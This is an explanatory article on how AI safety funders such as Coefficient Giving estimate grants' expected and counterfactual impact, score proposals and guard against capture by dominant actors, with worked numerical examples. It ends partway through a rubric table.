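# Selecting AI Safety Grants by Expected Impact and Detecting Capture by Dominant Actors

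## What AI safety funders do, and what capture means

AI safety is research, policy work and training aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Few AI safety organisations have anything to sell, so most depend on grants from philanthropists. Donors gave around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $400 million, and it plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026.

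Grantmakers, the people who choose the recipients, try to judge a grant's expected impact, which is the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. They need to count only the grant's counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened anyway, including funding from others. To make this judgment, they also need a theory of change, the chain of steps that should lead from a project's work to a better outcome.

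An early grant to the training programme MATS shows how the terms apply. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to MATS, then a side project of some students with ties to Stanford who wanted a summer course to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The theory of change was that engineers would take the course, then take jobs in the field, and their work would make AI systems safer. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, counts the grant among Coefficient's successes. The first cohort had five fellows, cohorts now have around 100, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. These figures don't measure the grant's counterfactual impact, because some alumni would have found such jobs anyway and another donor might have given the $250,000. They also don't measure whether the alumni's work makes AI systems safer.

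### Who gives, and how much

Manifund, a platform where people post grant proposals publicly, keeps a running list of AI safety funders. The figures below come from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of 1 November and cover only AI safety, as far as Manifund could separate it out.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Public grant lists; a staff member's forecast |
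| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate, from $130M or more in grants nearing completion in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A staff post; a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The 2026 figure is a ceiling and includes other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations; main round only for 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Programme announcement; estimate for 2026 |
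| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Own data; ten months scaled up to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $1.2M | $4M | Public grants database; estimate for 2026 |

Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that holds a 26 percent stake in OpenAI. It promised at least $1 billion for 2026 across all its programmes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its work on AI risk. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. SFF organises funding rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Moskovitz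 joined as a second funder in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports academic research. Manifund offers regranting, which gives individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgment. The LTFF specialised in small and speculative projects and made more than 820 grants, totalling just under $35 million, before its managers closed it in August 2026.

The figures in the table are less certain than they look. The bulletin counts some money twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and a fund called AISTOF distributes part of its money through Manifund. Manifund does not think this double counting changes the overall picture much. There are also gaps. Coefficient's public database omits some large grants, including $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and the OpenAI Foundation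 had still not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November.

### The course of a grant

The most familiar way for funders to find projects is through open applications. The Transformative AI Fund takes applications all year, and anyone can post a proposal on Manifund. SFF works in rounds, and winning a Speculation Grant guarantees an applicant a place in one. About 40 people can make these faster grants, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. A funder can also issue a request for proposals, which is a public call for projects on topics it chooses. Schmidt Sciences ran three in 2026.

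Many funders prefer to find grantees themselves. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees by approaching them, and Macroscopic does not answer most of the proposals it receives. A funder can also create a new organisation by identifying a gap, outlining a project to fill it and recruiting a founder. Coefficient opened a general call for founders, Project Tailwind, in September 2026. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for the programme set out $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea, $2 million to $20 million for launching an organisation, and $20 million to over $200 million for scaling one up.

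How projects reach a funder determines whose ideas it considers. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for. Coefficient has moved toward starting projects itself. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that critical gaps in the field drew no good applications, and that his team at Coefficient closed a request for proposals to free up staff to found new groups. Both funders may be right about the projects they have in mind, but Coefficient's approach makes a portfolio depend more heavily on how a few staff members see the field.

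The next steps vary by funder. *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual sequence at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. After a first conversation, the investigator writes a short note for senior colleagues, though some teams skip this step. If the colleagues agree, the investigation typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually need four to six months. The investigator asks what the applicant would do, why it would matter, what might go wrong, and how the applicant would use grants of different sizes.

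According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. They reserve rough calculations for narrower questions, such as the chance that a bill passes Congress. They also have to judge the applicants, who may slant the facts, so investigators consult former colleagues and neutral experts.

The investigator then makes the case in writing to a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within one to two weeks. An outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, does the legal checks and pays the grant. Over 99.5% of grants approved internally go on to receive funding, so the internal decision largely determines which grants are made. That decision has also become simpler, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's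 *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In one example from the post, Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

When approving a grant, a grantmaker may fund only one part of an organisation's work, change the length of the grant, or hold back the second half of the money until the grantee reaches a milestone. Hazell points out that a grantmaker can also ask the applicant for a more ambitious plan and a bigger budget.

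Supervision is light after the money goes out. Coefficient Giving does not require written reports by default. For most grants, the investigator checks in by phone or with a form, commonly every six months. As the end date approaches, an eligible grantee goes through a new investigation, which resembles the first but gives more weight to progress since then. Much of what the funder knows by that point has come from the grantee.

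### Why grantmakers' time runs out before the money

Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams, so $1 billion spread over them is about $23 million each. Longview Philanthropy had six AI grantmakers going into 2026, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. In March 2026, Hazell estimated that investigating and recommending AI safety grants took up 30 to 60 full-time posts worldwide, though he calls this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes.

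Hazell says that in two and a half years at Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them properly, even though they plausibly cleared the funding bar (the lowest expected impact per dollar that a funder will accept). Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He says that without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

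Scott Alexander, a blogger who has evaluated grants for SFF, challenged this in the comments under Muehlhauser's post. He named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million, and noted that SFF's temporary evaluators move millions to groups like these after a month or two of looking into them. He argued that if this is easy, Coefficient could do it too, and if it is hard, SFF should stop. Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can be short of money for several reasons. It may want to diversify its funders, or extra funding may do some good but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar. It may have found a use for more money only since its last grant, or it may be waiting for an investigation that nobody has time to start. He added that founding new groups takes far more time and context than responding to applications, which as far as he knew was nearly all that SFF did.

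That reply concedes part of the point. Wanting other funders and keeping a high bar are not staffing problems, so hiring would close only some of the gaps Alexander had in mind. EA Funds instead thinks the bottleneck is a shortage of organisations that can hire people and run projects. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing lead doubts that evaluator hours are the largest constraint and cares more about the field's ability to notice important considerations it has underrated.

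Those who say that staff time is the problem may have an interest in saying so. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, Hazell was encouraging readers to enter the profession, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder. They could still be right, since Coefficient has acted as though the constraint is real, shortening its investigations and cutting approval steps while its budget grew.

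The shortage affects the quality of selection whether or not it is the tightest limit. A grantmaker with a long queue needs quick ways to say no, and one told 80,000 Hours that he looks for whatever information would let him do so fastest. Quick judgments probably favour people the grantmaker already knows. They also make rejections hard to interpret, since an outsider cannot tell whether the funder found a project weak or never looked closely. Other funders face the same difficulty. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a shared database for funders, says that experienced grantmakers' real opinions stay in private conversations and that each funder has to work out the same things from scratch.

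The mistakes may not become clear over time, either. Unlike a business, which loses revenue when it misjudges its customers, an AI safety project may spend years on an outcome that Coefficient Giving calls "nearly impossible to measure: avoiding a catastrophe".

### Concentration, influence, conflict of interest and capture

Grantmakers who are short of time and feedback rely on other people's money, information and advice. In AI safety, much of all three comes from dominant actors, meaning companies, vendors, funders or other stakeholders large enough to affect what a whole field works on. Four terms describe what this reliance may lead to, and writers often conflate them.

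Concentration is the degree to which money comes from, or goes to, a few people or organisations. Influence is any effect that an outside party has on a funder's decisions, for better or worse. A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal tie that could affect a decision, whether or not it does. Capture is a lasting bias in grant decisions towards a dominant actor's interests and away from the funder's stated aims, intended or not.

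Suppose a fund exists to pay for independent tests of AI models. Its funding is concentrated if shareholders of one AI company supply 70 percent of its money. If the company's engineers explain which tests are feasible and the fund rewrites its call for proposals in response, the company has influenced the fund, quite possibly for the better. An evaluator who owns shares in the company and scores a proposal to audit it has a conflict of interest, even if her score is fair. The fund would be captured if, year after year, it turned down audits of the company that its own criteria favoured and instead paid for work that the company found convenient.

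AI safety funding is concentrated. Coefficient Giving accounts for about three quarters of the 2025 money in the table above and about three fifths of the money expected for 2026. Conflicts of interest are also common. Coefficient's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many team members have close personal ties to the organisations and communities that benefit from its grants, and it requires investigators to keep a list of these ties. The policy defines a conflict as one between a person's private interests and official duties. A fund could follow such a rule fully and still become captured if none of its staff had a personal stake but all of them relied on the same company for their view of the field. Capture therefore has to be established from the pattern of decisions over time, because neither the size of Coefficient's share nor the length of its disclosure lists is enough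 to establish it.

Grant selection and capture detection belong together because people supply the numbers and information behind every estimate of expected impact, and their biases can skew the result even when the arithmetic is sound. To value a proposed audit of an AI company, a grantmaker has to judge whether the method would work, whether the company would change anything in response, and whether someone else would fund the audit. The people who know most about these questions may work at the company, hope to work there, or depend on the same funder as the applicant. If each of them slightly biases their answer against the audit, its estimated impact can fall below the funding threshold, and the rejection will look like ordinary judgment.

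Detecting capture also depends on estimating impact. A portfolio full of work that an AI company likes may be a sign of capture, or the company may be right about which work is useful. To tell the difference, people who don't rely on that company for money or information need to estimate the value of both the chosen and the rejected projects.

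## Estimating the expected impact of a grant

A grantmaker can estimate expected impact numerically by breaking the theory of change into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying. The hard parts are deciding what the final result would be worth and working out what would have happened without the grant.

### A worked case

Suppose a team asks a fund for $500,000 to build a test of whether AI models behave differently when nobody seems to be watching. The fund measures value in arbitrary units, which is enough for comparing grants. It estimates a 50% chance that the team delivers a working test and, if it does, a 20% chance that a large AI company or a regulator adopts it, which would be worth 100 units. Multiplying these three numbers gives an expected value of 10 units. The fund also sees a 5% chance that the project does harm, perhaps because a company cites a weak test as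 proof that its model is safe. It puts that loss at 20 units, which lowers the expected value by 1 unit, to 9.

Those 9 units count in full only if nobody else would have paid. The fund thinks there is a 60% chance that another funder would have. In that case the grant doesn't cause the project to happen. It saves the other funder $500,000, and the benefit is whatever that funder does with the money. If the other funder's bar is 0.5 units per $100,000, the money should buy about 2.5 units elsewhere. The full estimate is:

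> expected impact = chance that nobody else pays × (delivery × adoption × value − chance of harm × loss) + chance that another funder pays × value of what it does with the money saved
>
> 0.4 × (10 − 1) + 0.6 × 2.5 = 5.1 units

The fund has the same bar, so its $500,000 has to buy at least 2.5 units, and the grant passes comfortably. If the chance of adoption is 5% instead of 20%, the total drops to 2.1 and the grant fails; the break-even point is 7%. A grantmaker who can't say whether the chance of adoption is 15% or 25% may still be confident that it is above 7%, which is enough to decide.

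When both funders have the same bar, the possibility of other funding shrinks the gain from a good grant but can't turn it into a bad one. The result changes if the other funder would leave the money it saved unspent. Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a staff shortage that makes this a real possibility. If the saved money did no good at all, the total would be 3.6 units, and the grant would fail once the chance of other funding rose above 72%.

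Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, calls it uncooperative and generally bad for a funder to always wait and pay only for what nobody else will, though he says he doesn't know how funders should share costs. If two funders both follow this policy, each can wait for the other while the team seeking funding takes jobs elsewhere.

The evidence for this part of the estimate is usually thin and often comes from people with a stake in the answer. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a grantmaker there writes that two founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without his first grant. Their company later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its start-up cohort. The founders may be right, but grantees have reason to flatter a funder, and the post argues for becoming a grantmaker.

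If the team would otherwise do useful safety work elsewhere, the fund also has to subtract the value of that work from the 9 units. Stein-Perlman makes this correction before he calls a project ten times better than his bar. He also points out that counterfactual impacts don't add up to the total. If a project needs its founder, its grantmaker and its donor, each can truthfully claim all of its value. Coefficient's global health team sometimes divides the credit instead, so the shares add up to 100%. Both methods are defensible, but a funder that mixes them will rank its grants wrongly.

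### The value of the next dollar

No fund can build an estimate like this for every idea, so many start with a coarser filter. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* uses a problem's importance, its neglect by other funders, and its tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. The three can be multiplied. Suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units, that doubling the money spent on it would solve 5% of it, and that current spending is $10 million. Another $100,000 raises spending by 1%, which solves roughly 0.05% of the problem and yields 0.5 units, the same as the bar in the worked case. If spending were already $20 million, the same $100,000 would yield half as much.

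The filter applies to a whole problem area, so it can't be used to separate good projects from bad ones within that area. But Stein-Perlman thinks choosing the right area matters more than choosing the right project within it, because the next project in a great area can be far more than ten times as good as the next one in a mediocre area.

The returns to funding a single project diminish as the grant grows. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, in *Our grantmaking process*, gives the example of a researcher who does good work with $100,000 but might not be able to use millions productively. A strong record on a small budget is therefore weak evidence for a large grant. Returns also diminish across a funder's portfolio, because a funder that pays for its best options first has to accept weaker ones as its budget grows. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, lowered its funding bar in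 2026 from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, and estimated that the change might allow $90 million in grants it would not otherwise have made that year.

#### Betting on a few large successes

Hits-based giving follows from taking expected value literally. In Coefficient's example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Funders who take this approach accept many failures because they expect a few successes to make up for them. Supporters often compare it with venture capital. According to *High risk, high reward philanthropy*, about 20% of deals produce 90% of the returns in the best-performing venture funds.

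The comparison with investing fails in two ways. An investor eventually learns from the sale price which investments succeeded, but an AI safety funder may never find out which grants did. A grant can also leave the world worse off, whereas an investor's loss is limited to the amount invested. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund tries to screen out projects that could speed up AI progress or make a dangerous system look safe. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising idea.

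Hits-based giving also does not make risk a good sign. A Coefficient author wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they at first expected the most cost-effective grants to be either very safe or very risky, but later concluded that high-impact giving is possible at any level of risk.

A better reason to look for hits is the size of the gains. Stein-Perlman compares two grantmakers. One finds a $1 million project that is ten times as good as the bar and gets it funded with money that would otherwise have gone to a project at the bar, a gain worth $9 million. The other correctly approves a $1 million project that is 1.5 times as good as the bar, a gain worth $500,000. The first has done 18 times as much good. If this difference is typical, a fund should spend less time on close calls and more on finding or creating exceptional projects.

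#### Paying now or waiting to learn

The value of a grant can depend heavily on when it is made. In 2026, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of whether AI models manipulate people (Founders Pledge, *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, 2026). The tests were meant to be ready by 2 August, when the EU's AI Office was to gain enforcement powers. If the same work had been funded later, the tests would have been less likely to be adopted.

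Coefficient Giving makes a broader argument for speed. It thinks money organisations receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It also expects transformative AI soon, which would leave less time for later grants to do any good.

The argument for waiting is that funders learn. Stein-Perlman says that almost all of his friends who know a lot about donating regret the donations they made until recently. He thinks waiting is usually better than giving sooner for a donor who is poorly informed now and expects to know more later.

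A funder can also pay for a pilot before deciding on a full grant. For example, a $10 million project might have a 30% chance of being worth 200 units and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. At the bar used above, $10 million has to buy 50 units. The project's expected value is 60 units, so funding it right away gains 10 units over the bar. If a $1 million pilot would reveal whether the project is worth 200 units or nothing, the fund could pay the $10 million only in the good case, where it gains 150 units over the bar. The pilot costs the equivalent of 5 units, so the expected gain becomes 0.3 × 150 − 5, or 40 units. Real pilots are less conclusive, and some opportunities expire before the results arrive.

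Some small grants make sense mainly as experiments. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's team, then working through the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to fund Robert Miles's explanatory videos on AI safety. Other funders doubted that such videos were useful, and the team made the grant partly to find out. The team kept funding him and counts the first grant among its better ones.

### Why the best-looking estimates are too high

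Even a careful fund with no bias will overestimate the grants it chooses. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. An option can rank highest because it is good or because its value was overestimated.

Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and the fund's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. With ten worthless projects it will average 1.5, and with 500, the number that 80,000 Hours says a single request for proposals might attract, it will average about 3. The overestimate is smaller when the projects' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulation results, but the gap between the chosen option's estimate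 and its true value still shrank as the true values moved further apart.

The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is normal for projects of that kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. If both the true values and the errors follow a bell curve, the formula is:

> corrected value = prior mean + prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance) × (estimate − prior mean)

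The prior mean is the value of a typical project, and the prior variance measures how widely projects differ. Suppose a typical project is worth 1 unit, the standard deviation across projects is 1, and the fund estimates that a new proposal is worth 5, with a standard error of 2. The variances are 1 and 4, so the fund should keep 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of the difference between 5 and 1, which gives a corrected value of 1.8.

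The correction can change how proposals rank. A second proposal with an estimate of 3 and an error of only 0.5 has a corrected value of 2.6, so it moves ahead of the first. The correction lowers the estimates for vague, ambitious proposals the most, which conflicts with hits-based giving.

How far they are at odds depends on the shape of the prior. If a few projects are a hundred times better than the typical one, a bell curve is the wrong model and an extreme estimate deserves more trust than the formula gives it. AI safety has too few measured results to settle which prior is closer to the truth, so choosing one is a matter of judgment. Coefficient takes a middle position. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and it notes that failed high-risk bets can have real downsides. It therefore says uncertainty can be a practical reason to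 favour a safer grant, even when a riskier one has a high expected value on paper.

#### What other funders' refusals reveal

Adverse selection makes matters worse, because the projects still looking for money include those that other funders have examined and rejected. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and an earlier funder turned down 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. A proposal it rejected then has only a 27% chance of being good.

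The worked case needs a correction for the same reason. The 9 units count toward the total only when nobody else would pay, and then the project is more likely to have a flaw that others noticed. If their refusal lowers the estimated chance of adoption from 20% to 10%, the total falls from 5.1 units to 3.1. The grant still passes, but with much less room for error.

The obvious solution is to ask the other funders, as Stein-Perlman recommends. They can't always answer fully, because some of what they know is confidential. A fund that treats every rejection as a warning will also miss good projects that other funders rejected only for lack of time.

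The unilateralist's curse arises when any one funder can make a potentially harmful project happen. If ten funders independently judge a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 65%. The most optimistic funder effectively makes the decision, and is often the one who has made the biggest mistake.

For this reason, a fund that is alone in liking a risky project should lower its estimate and ask what the others saw. Coefficient does not require consensus for its grants, because it thinks consensus filters out unusual ideas. That policy is sound when the worst outcome is wasted money, but it is harder to defend when a grant could speed up dangerous research or provoke a political backlash. Coefficient does ask its staff to consider the worst plausible case.

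Consulting other funders also carries a risk. Coefficient provides most of the money in the field, so checking with other funders largely means checking with Coefficient. If small funders drop every project it dislikes, the whole field will repeat its mistakes.

### What funders calculate in practice

Coefficient Giving has an explicit bar for its work on global health and wellbeing. According to Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, one unit is the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units. Each dollar of a grant should produce about 2,000 units (the "2,000x bar"), which is equivalent to a year of healthy life for every $50.

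Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025), published under Coefficient's former name, applies the bar to a $350,000 project to validate a handheld scanner that detects lead in paint. Paint accounts for an assumed 5% of the harm from lead in poorer countries, and countries with 20% of that harm might adopt the scanner. The investigator gave it a 50% chance of becoming a recognised method and expected it to remove 32% of the harm from paint where countries used it. Multiplying these figures gives an expected reduction of 0.16% in the total harm from lead. The investigator then gave the scanner's development 10% of the credit, assumed that the grant would bring it forward by eight years, and assigned 80% of the development credit to the funder. The result was about 6,500x.

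Open Philanthropy reports that the grant still clears the bar if any one input is at the pessimistic end of its range. If the chance of validation, the number of countries, the two reductions in leaded paint and the share of credit are all at their low ends, however, the result is about 650x, well below the bar. That combination is unlikely, but it shows how quickly modest errors compound when many estimates are multiplied.

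80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient does not apply the 2,000x bar to AI safety, where it relies less on calculation. It thinks it is reasonable to assume that Coefficient doesn't see its AI safety grants as substantially less valuable, since otherwise Coefficient would not make them. But that assumption is about Coefficient's beliefs, which a bar is supposed to test. Without a comparable figure for AI safety, outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient's standard has fallen as its budget has grown past $1 billion.

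The lead calculation works because researchers have studied how lead in a child's blood affects later income and health. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much an adopted AI test reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Some funders still make estimates. A Longview Philanthropy representative said in the online discussion *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?* that the organization uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises donors on AI safety. Stein-Perlman goes further and quantifies whatever he can. In a comment on the worth of safety researchers, he valued a year of work by the field's nonprofits at about 50 billion times the value of a marginal dollar. If one researcher accounts for a five-thousandth of that, a year of the researcher's work is worth $10 million, but this result depends on the 50 billion estimate.

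#### Measuring something closer to hand

Most public attempts count an intermediate result instead of estimating the final value. The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, built models that count years of research, adjusted for the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. The models estimate 4.7 adjusted years per $1 million for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for students, 340 for undergraduate stipends, and 29,000 for a social event at a machine learning conference.

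Differences that large would settle almost any funding decision if the inputs were reliable, but *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which presents the student models, states that most assumptions came second-hand after "a short moment of thought", and that the modellers had not discussed the Atlas figures with its key organisers. The results also depend on how the value of research changes over time. In the models, research loses 20% of its value each year, so one year of research today is worth six years of research eight years from now. If research instead gained 20% a year, one year today would be worth less than a quarter of a year then. Choosing between these rates changes the value of a programme for today's students by a factor of about 26.

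In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch (2025) counted minutes of viewing per dollar, adjusted for the audience, the clarity of the message and their own agreement with it. They gave one creator a score of 18. He replied that they had underestimated his viewing by a factor of ten and overestimated his costs by a factor of three, and that his score should be 389. Abramovitch accepted that some data might need correcting but stood by the costs, because he had counted unpaid time for everyone. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a response to the study, argued that minutes of viewing are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

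#### Forecasts at different levels of funding

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, tried another approach in 2026. For *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, its system forecast what 18 AI safety projects would achieve if a donor gave each one none, part, or all of the money it wanted. Each forecast addressed whether a named outsider, such as a regulator or an AI company, would by the end of 2028 take a costly and publicly documented action based on the project's new work. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

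*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by the company's staff, explains why the forecasts have to be causal. A careful donor tends to choose projects that would succeed anyway, so funded projects may do better than unfunded ones even if the money changes nothing. The forecasts therefore compare the same project with and without the donation, and allow for other donors stepping in. The last two columns below show the forecast gains divided by the amounts of money.

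| Project and outcome | No donation | Part | Full | Points per $100,000, first part | Points per $100,000, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians outside the US back its campaign statements | 39% | 54% ($250,000) | 70% ($1M) | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Evitable: two national politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | 57% | 71% ($300,000) | 83% ($1.49M) | 4.7 | 1.0 |
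| GPAI Policy Lab: an outside body uses or cites its methods for verifying AI training | 11% | 16% ($250,000) | 27% ($2.47M) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp: recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | 16% | 20% ($20,000) | 26% ($50,000) | 20 | 20 |
| Timaeus: two unaffiliated groups use its research methods | 46% | 47% ($150,000) | 49% ($589,000) | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Returns clearly diminish for the first three. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds almost as much as the next $750,000. The ranking also depends on the measure, since ControlAI has the largest total gain of the 18 projects but AI Safety Camp gains far more per dollar. Neither comparison shows which grant is better, because 250 signatures and two adopted research outputs may differ greatly in value.

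Timaeus gains so little because it has merged into Resolution, the organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient. FutureSearch concluded that funding on that scale heavily dilutes the effect of a small donation. A donor who read only the old proposal would have missed this.

In the worked case, FutureSearch estimates delivery and adoption together and accounts for money from other funders. It doesn't estimate the value of the outcome or of what those funders do with any money they save. It also warns that its system spends little effort on red flags that barely affect the forecast, so the chance of harm must be assessed separately.

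Nobody can check the forecasts until the end of 2028, but an early comparison gives some idea of how uncertain they are. FutureSearch gave Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, the same questions and background for three of the projects. For the GPAI Policy Lab, Claude put the chance of success without a donation at 28%, against FutureSearch's 11%. That 17-point gap is larger than the 16 points FutureSearch expected the full $2.47 million to add. Each system also found something useful. Claude found that the lab's chief executive sits on an EU scientific panel, and FutureSearch reduced ControlAI's own count of its supporters, which Claude had accepted, after checking who qualified.

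### Whether the numbers help

Stein-Perlman relies on calculation more than almost anyone in the field, but he thinks most people are right not to copy him because their estimates are often much worse than their intuitions. He suggests that most grantmakers instead keep a list of familiar projects that seem about equally good, note how those projects compare with the bar, and judge each new proposal against the list.

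Coefficient warns that models can overvalue what is easy to measure, which most disadvantages work such as basic research and policy change. Estimates in AI safety also go out of date quickly. A contributor to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* points out that a research topic can fall out of fashion within a few years and that an election can ruin the prospects of a group tied to one party. GiveWell can reuse a careful estimate for many years of grants, but an AI safety funder often can't.

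The best reason to write numbers down is that other people can correct them. The YouTube creator could challenge his score of 18 because the study showed how it was calculated. In the same discussion about an AI safety GiveWell, one contributor shared a rough model of a benchmark that tests how AI systems treat animals, and someone who knew the project replied that it had cost about a tenth of the model's figure. If a grantmaker had only felt that the benchmark was expensive, probably no one would have corrected them. Funders can also learn from their own numbers. More than a year after supporting a tuberculosis drug trial, Open Philanthropy lowered its estimate of the chance of success from 40% to 30% and raised its estimate of how much sooner the treatment would arrive from one year to three.

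For AI safety, the totals are not very reliable. The break-even points are more useful because they show a funder which question to investigate. In the worked case, that question is whether the chance of adoption is above 7%. Suppose the fund rejects the grant because an AI company's staff put the chance at 5%. If the fund records that figure and its source, an outsider can at least see that the rejection was based on the company's own estimate.

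## Written scoring or overall judgment

Funders that don't calculate a grant's impact compare the proposal with a list of criteria. They then either use a rubric, adding up points for stated kinds of evidence, or rely on overall judgment, in which a grantmaker weighs everything together and decides whether the project is good enough.

### The criteria funders publish

In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving listed six main considerations and said it would weigh them "holistically". The last column of the table below gives ordinary ways to check each one.

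| Criterion | What Coefficient wants to know | How a grantmaker can check |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Could the project plausibly make an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe? | Ask outside experts, such as former legislative staff, whether each step is realistic |
| Track record | Has the applicant run similar projects well, or shown signs of being able to? | Read past work; call former colleagues |
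| Strategic judgment | Does the applicant make sound decisions under uncertainty and explain the reasoning? | Ask about past decisions, then ask people who saw them made |
| Awareness of risks | Has the applicant picked out the failures that matter most? | Compare the applicant's list with an expert's |
| Cost-effectiveness | Is the budget reasonable for the work, counting the time it takes from other people? | Compare costs with those of similar projects |
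| Scale | Does the request suit a first grant, typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years? | Read the budget; ask what a smaller grant would pay for |

Applicants began with a short form that Coefficient expected to take no more than an hour. Coefficient assessed the form mainly on theory of change, track record and strategic judgment. Those who got through wrote a full proposal, which took two to six hours. Coefficient could send any application to outside advisers.

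Other funders' lists overlap with this one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* add neglectedness, meaning how likely very similar work would be to happen soon without the grant. This concerns counterfactual impact, which is not a separate criterion among Coefficient Giving's six. Proposals with a lot of commercial value tend to do badly on neglectedness. In a different call, Coefficient used two main criteria: how likely the project was to succeed, and how much its success could improve high-stakes decisions.

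The checks are weaker than the lists suggest. Past output helps a grantmaker judge established researchers but not newcomers. The usefulness of a reference depends on who gives it. A commenter on *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) objected that referees have almost no incentive to be honest, and that people who worked with someone as a software engineer don't know whether that person could run an organisation. Even with honest references, a grantmaker still has to decide how much an applicant's history should count. 80,000 Hours describes a composite applicant, based on several real cases, whose last project fell apart because they screamed at subordinates, but who has since taken anger management training and seems to get on with their new team.

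Outside experts disagree, so the grantmaker also has to choose whom to trust. It helps if the funder names its experts, because applicants can then at least look up their ties. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million that closed in October 2026, lists six advisers, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

Kim thinks part of the difficulty comes from judging the idea and the person at once. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, separates the two judgments by inviting people to propose projects they don't intend to run. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and then helps find someone to lead the project. A funder with a finished plan only has to judge whether a given person can carry it out.

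### One proposal judged both ways

Suppose two former legislative aides and a machine learning engineer ask a fund for $400,000 to spend a year drafting a state law that would make AI companies report serious incidents. The fund scores proposals on a 100-point rubric and approves any that get at least 75.

| Criterion | Evidence that earns full points | Available | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Named legislators willing to sponsor the bill, and a realistic route to a vote | 25 | 20 |
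| Track record | The applicants have led two similar projects to completion | 20 | 5 |
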